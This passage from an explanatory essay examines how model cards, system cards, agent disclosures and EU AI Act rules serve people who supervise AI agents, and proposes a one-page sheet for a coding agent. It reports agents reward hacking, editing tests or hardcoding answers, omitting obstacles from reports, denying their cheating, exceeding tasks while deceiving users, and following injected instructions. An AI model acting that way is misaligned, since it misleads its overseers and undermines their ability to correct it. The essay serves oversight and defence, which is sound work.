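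A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Much of this describes how the model behaves. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions, not just as one average. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". A supervisor could apply that limit by checking the length of the text, without understanding the model.

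"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists its expected readers as model developers, programmers building products, policymakers, organisations choosing a model, and people affected by its decisions. The list doesn't include anyone whose job is to watch the model and step in. This omission made sense at the time, since the paper's two examples were a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

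Developers often fill in the parts of the documentation that matter least to a supervisor. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which developers tended to describe training but neglect evaluations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. That gives developers a reason to write cards, but it concerns how people choose a model and doesn't show whether cards help them supervise it.

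System cards are usually longer and cover more of the product around the model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic publish them for their leading models, and Meta has published 22 for systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose. *Blueprints of Trust* describes the section on known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful for adopters. Supervisors could use it too, if they can find the relevant line. For example, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models more often leave known obstacles out of their reports. A programmer reading such a report needs to know this, but the finding appears among many test results unrelated to the programmer's work.

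### What developers disclose about agents

A model card can miss how an agent built on the model behaves, because that also depends on the agent's tools, memory and permissions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields for each. Of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation (eight per agent), 135 were empty. The share of empty entries was highest for agents that automate business tasks (66%) and lowest for chat products with tools (44%).

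| What the public information documents | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of actions, with the agent's reasoning | 10 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents.

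The Index records only what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so an agent with no documented stop button may still have one. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The information dates from the end of 2025, and some of it has probably changed.

Still, a supervisor can't use a control that nobody has described. Four agents act autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Better documentation would not fix every case, since Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, gives users little opportunity to intervene between their request and the result.

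The developer of an AI agent often cannot write the whole manual. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, HubSpot supplies the platform, but its customers choose the agent's permissions and the events that trigger it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues call the agent a joint product. The supervisor's employer therefore has to document the connections and permissions, while the developer is better placed to measure how often the model fails.

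### Whether readers can use what they find

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they explored model documentation (*Interactive Model Cards*, 2022). Ten were specialists in fields such as language processing and AI ethics, and the others were analysts who used models at work without expert training. One specialist thought a standard model card resembled the summary of an academic paper. Another considered it "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. Several wanted more guidance. One pointed out that people without training in machine learning don't necessarily know what to look for, and another wanted the card to suggest which results to examine.

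Crisan and colleagues designed an interactive card that lets readers try their own sentences on the model and compare its performance on different kinds of text. Readers can predict how the model will respond and see whether they are right, which is closer to how operators learn. The researchers collected opinions but did not measure whether the card helped anyone catch a mistake.

Bogucka and colleagues did measure performance. They gave 235 people descriptions of two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each person had a one-page card for one system and a full report for the other, then wrote an email for or against using each system. The card and the report covered the same subjects, but the report described them at greater length.

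| Readers | Usability of the card (out of 100) | Usability of the report | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 67 | 59 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 69 | 58 | 58% |
| General public | 63 | 49 | 70% |

With the card, people finished sooner and wrote better emails. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used, so the result is more convincing than the preferences alone. But writing an email about whether to adopt a system, with the card in view, is much easier than remembering a line from the card when an agent goes wrong.

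Different readers may also need different versions of the same facts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents test results in a plain summary for regulators and non-technical readers and in a more detailed view for researchers. The summary includes statements about gaps in the evidence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees liked the cards, and one praised the time they save. A third view, for supervisors, would need to leave out most of the test results and explain what to do about those that remain.

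### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make some documentation compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 specifies what the provider, usually the developer, must tell the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions for use that cover, among other things:

- the system's purpose and tested accuracy
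- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks
- the measures for human oversight
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- maintenance, including software updates
- how to collect and interpret the system's logs, where relevant.

The article requires details of the training data only "when appropriate", which puts the emphasis on behaviour and use, where the evidence suggests it should be. But the instructions must be both "concise" and "complete", and a cautious provider could meet the second requirement with a long list like the 41 limitations that had no measurable benefit for drivers. The article does not require providers to test whether people can use the instructions.

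The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate, to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Making supervisors aware of AI errors and automation bias is a weak remedy for over-reliance. General warnings that a language model can make mistakes have had the poorest results of any intervention against AI errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause over-reliance. For example, a reviewer whose employer expects 200 approvals an hour will probably approve some bad decisions, however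 well the provider has explained automation bias.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set later dates. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

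The same regulation softened a separate training duty for providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk categories, so its supervisor may never receive the instructions that Article 13 describes.

### What a supervisor can do with a cheating rate

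Independent testers have started publishing how often agents misbehave. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

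These differences are large enough to help a company choose a model and a supervisor decide how much to check. Gray Swan warns in its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate of cheating adds up. Suppose an agent gets 20 such chances in a day, and cheating on one does not change how likely it is to cheat on the others.

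| Model | Published rate | Expected number of cheats in 20 chances | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.8 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 12.6 | Almost 100% |

Even with the most honest model, a supervisor who never checks would probably miss an instance of cheating within a couple of weeks. But a single rate does not help the supervisor find it, just as players could not tell from Marvin's overall accuracy which objects it got wrong.

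The rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on that test, but the rate was 11%, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. A supervisor should therefore not treat either figure as the probability that the agent faked its work on a particular task.

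A supervisor would benefit more from knowing which shortcuts an agent takes and when. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks in which they can skip a verification step, infer the answer from information near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluate their work. Someone who knew that an agent mostly skips verification could look for the missing step in its record. IT Brew also reports that an instruction such as "Do your own work", which a supervisor can easily add to the task, can sometimes reduce cheating.

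Gray Swan also measures vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives attack success rates within 15 attacks that range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. People can recognise when this risk arises, because an agent can only follow a hidden instruction if it reads something an outsider could have written. A supervisor with a vulnerable model can block its access to web pages and email, or check its actions more closely after it has read them.

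### A one-page sheet for a coding agent

The sheet below gives invented rates for an invented agent that works on a sports club's billing program. A real sheet would need rates from tests of the whole agent, with the tools and permissions it has at work.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What can it reach and change? | It can change every file in the billing folder, including the tests, and it can change the practice database. It can read web pages. It cannot reach the live database. Its code affects members only after you press "Release". |
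| What do its messages show? | "Tests passed" shows that the code gave the expected answers to the examples in the test files. It does not show that those examples cover refunds, or that the agent left the test files alone. "Finished" shows that the agent has stopped. It does not show that it carried out every step. |
| When does it go wrong? | With several entries for the same member, it was wrong in 6 of 20 trials. On other billing tasks, it was wrong in 1 of 20. When a test kept failing, it changed the test in 2 of 40 trials. Nobody has tried it with foreign currencies. (Version 3.2, tested on 1 December 2026.) |
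| What would expose a hidden mistake? | Choose a member who has a charge and a refund, work out the total by hand, and compare it with the program's answer. Open the list of changed files and read any change to a test. |
| How do you stop it and undo its work? | Press "Stop". A command that is already running will finish first. "Restore" brings back the files but not anything deleted from the practice database, so copy the database before you start. |

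Nobody has tested a sheet like this on people who supervise agents. The evidence for it comes mostly from studies of other machines and tasks, so applying it to coding agents is an inference.

The evidence for the entry on connections comes from the phaser panel, where knowing how the parts were connected helped people work out what to do. Someone with the diagram could infer what an unlit lamp meant. Similarly, someone who knows that the agent can change the tests can infer that a passed test may mean less than it appears to. But the panel had four parts with fixed connections, whereas an agent can write and run a new program, which may give it a route that the sheet does not list.

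Documents for supervisors should explain the agent's status messages, because many pilots could see a mode label without working out what the aircraft would do next. An agent's messages may also be false or incomplete. CyberScoop reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half called the cheating wrong when a user challenged them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. METR collected these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason not to accept "Finished" as proof that the agent completed the task.

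The evidence for listing failure conditions is mixed. Notes about where an AI fails gave people clear help with only one of six problem groups, and those notes appeared beside each case. The sheet therefore lists only a few conditions, all of which a programmer can recognise before seeing the answer, and the next entry explains what to do about them. "6 of 20" is better than "30%" here because it shows how few trials there were and because, according to evidence cited by Bogucka and colleagues, people who are less comfortable with numbers find such frequencies easier to understand. The line about foreign currencies should discourage readers from assuming that anything not listed is safe, although no experiment has tested whether such a line works.

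Evidence from people supervising an agent supports the entry on hidden mistakes. For most of the defects they missed, they had never produced the evidence that would have revealed them. Reading changes to the tests guards against a different problem, which is cheating by the agent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. An AI model that judged the agents' work was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, while additional hidden tests improved detection only minimally. An employer that can afford a second model as a judge should therefore probably use one. The judge would not replace the refund example, because an agent can misunderstand a requirement without cheating.

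Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study were unsure how to leave the approach mode, which is the best argument for printing the stop procedure and saying how quickly it works. The advice to copy the database needs no experiment to support it, because "Restore" does not restore the database.

An employer can also check the sheet before trying it on anyone, much as Kieras proposed checking a manual. Suppose the agent reports that it has finished a change to refunds and that the tests passed. The sheet should be enough for the supervisor to work out what to do:

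1. The tests may not cover refunds, so the message settles little.
2. A refund means at least two entries for one member, which is where this agent fails most often.
3. The supervisor therefore calculates one such member's total by hand and runs the program.
4. If the answer is wrong, no member has been affected, because the supervisor has not pressed "Release". The supervisor can restore the files and start again.

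The employer could repeat this with past failures, add any fact that turns out to be missing, and cut the lines that never help.

### An account of training, for comparison

The page could instead explain how developers train the model. A neural network starts with random numbers, called weights, and predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. An algorithm measures each error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Later, the developer gives the model tasks, such as programming problems, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

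All of this is true and would interest some supervisors, but it applies equally to correct and faulty code. It does not help the programmer decide whether to test a refund, find out what "Restore" leaves out, or stop the agent. In the writing-assistant experiment, people who had learned how a language model produces text were no better at catching its errors.

One part of the account is useful. In the report that TechRadar quotes, Gray Swan explains that when training rewards a model for getting its work past a check, the model may learn to satisfy the check and leave the actual work undone. A programmer could infer that the agent might alter a test. The sheet gives this warning more directly, with a rate and a place to look, but the explanation might help in situations the sheet does not cover, so a sentence about it would be worth adding. The rest of the account is more useful to the people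 who search for new failures and write the sheet.

### Objections to writing a sheet at all

Many people don't read manuals. The electronics experts in Kieras's study skipped most of their instructions, and a programmer running six agents may do the same. Part of the problem is length, which employers can change. Bogucka and colleagues' one-page card worked better than a full report, and they cite another study in which people without expertise found longer model cards harder to understand. The short version in that study made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, but that matters more to a company selling the model than to someone supervising it.

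Employers can also choose when people see the sheet. Developers already write instructions for an agent before they give it a task, which is a natural time to show its permissions and the conditions in which it fails. But drivers who had learned a system's limitations still ran into an obstacle, so reading the sheet is not enough. New supervisors should probably practise on work that contains a known mistake, and press "Stop" at least once before they need to.

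The sheet will also go out of date, some parts faster than others. The permissions change when the employer changes the settings, so software could fill in that entry from the settings, which would be more reliable than asking someone to remember them. The failure rates may change with every new version of the model, so the sheet should name the version. Mitchell and colleagues included it in their model cards partly so that readers could match known bugs to the right version. If the agent has changed and nobody has repeated the trials, the employer should remove the old rates, because a supervisor who trusts them may check the wrong work.

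Developers often find documentation tedious to write. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explores how to nudge them to write it and how to make it traceable. Article 13 will require instructions to cover planned changes and software updates, but only for high-risk systems.

Several of the entries would probably work better on a display than on a page. In process plants, a screen that showed how variables should relate helped people detect and diagnose faults. A coding agent's screen could put "the agent changed 2 test files" beside "Tests passed", so the supervisor would not have to remember to check for changed tests. It could also show a failure rate only when the task involves repeated entries, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their notes.

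However, the designer of such a screen needs to know which facts matter, and writing the sheet is an easy way to find out. Putting all the facts on the screen at once could backfire, as the diagram on Staderman's cluttered screen did. Some of the information is also most useful before there is anything to display. For example, a supervisor needs to know before the agent deletes anything that "Restore" does not cover the database.
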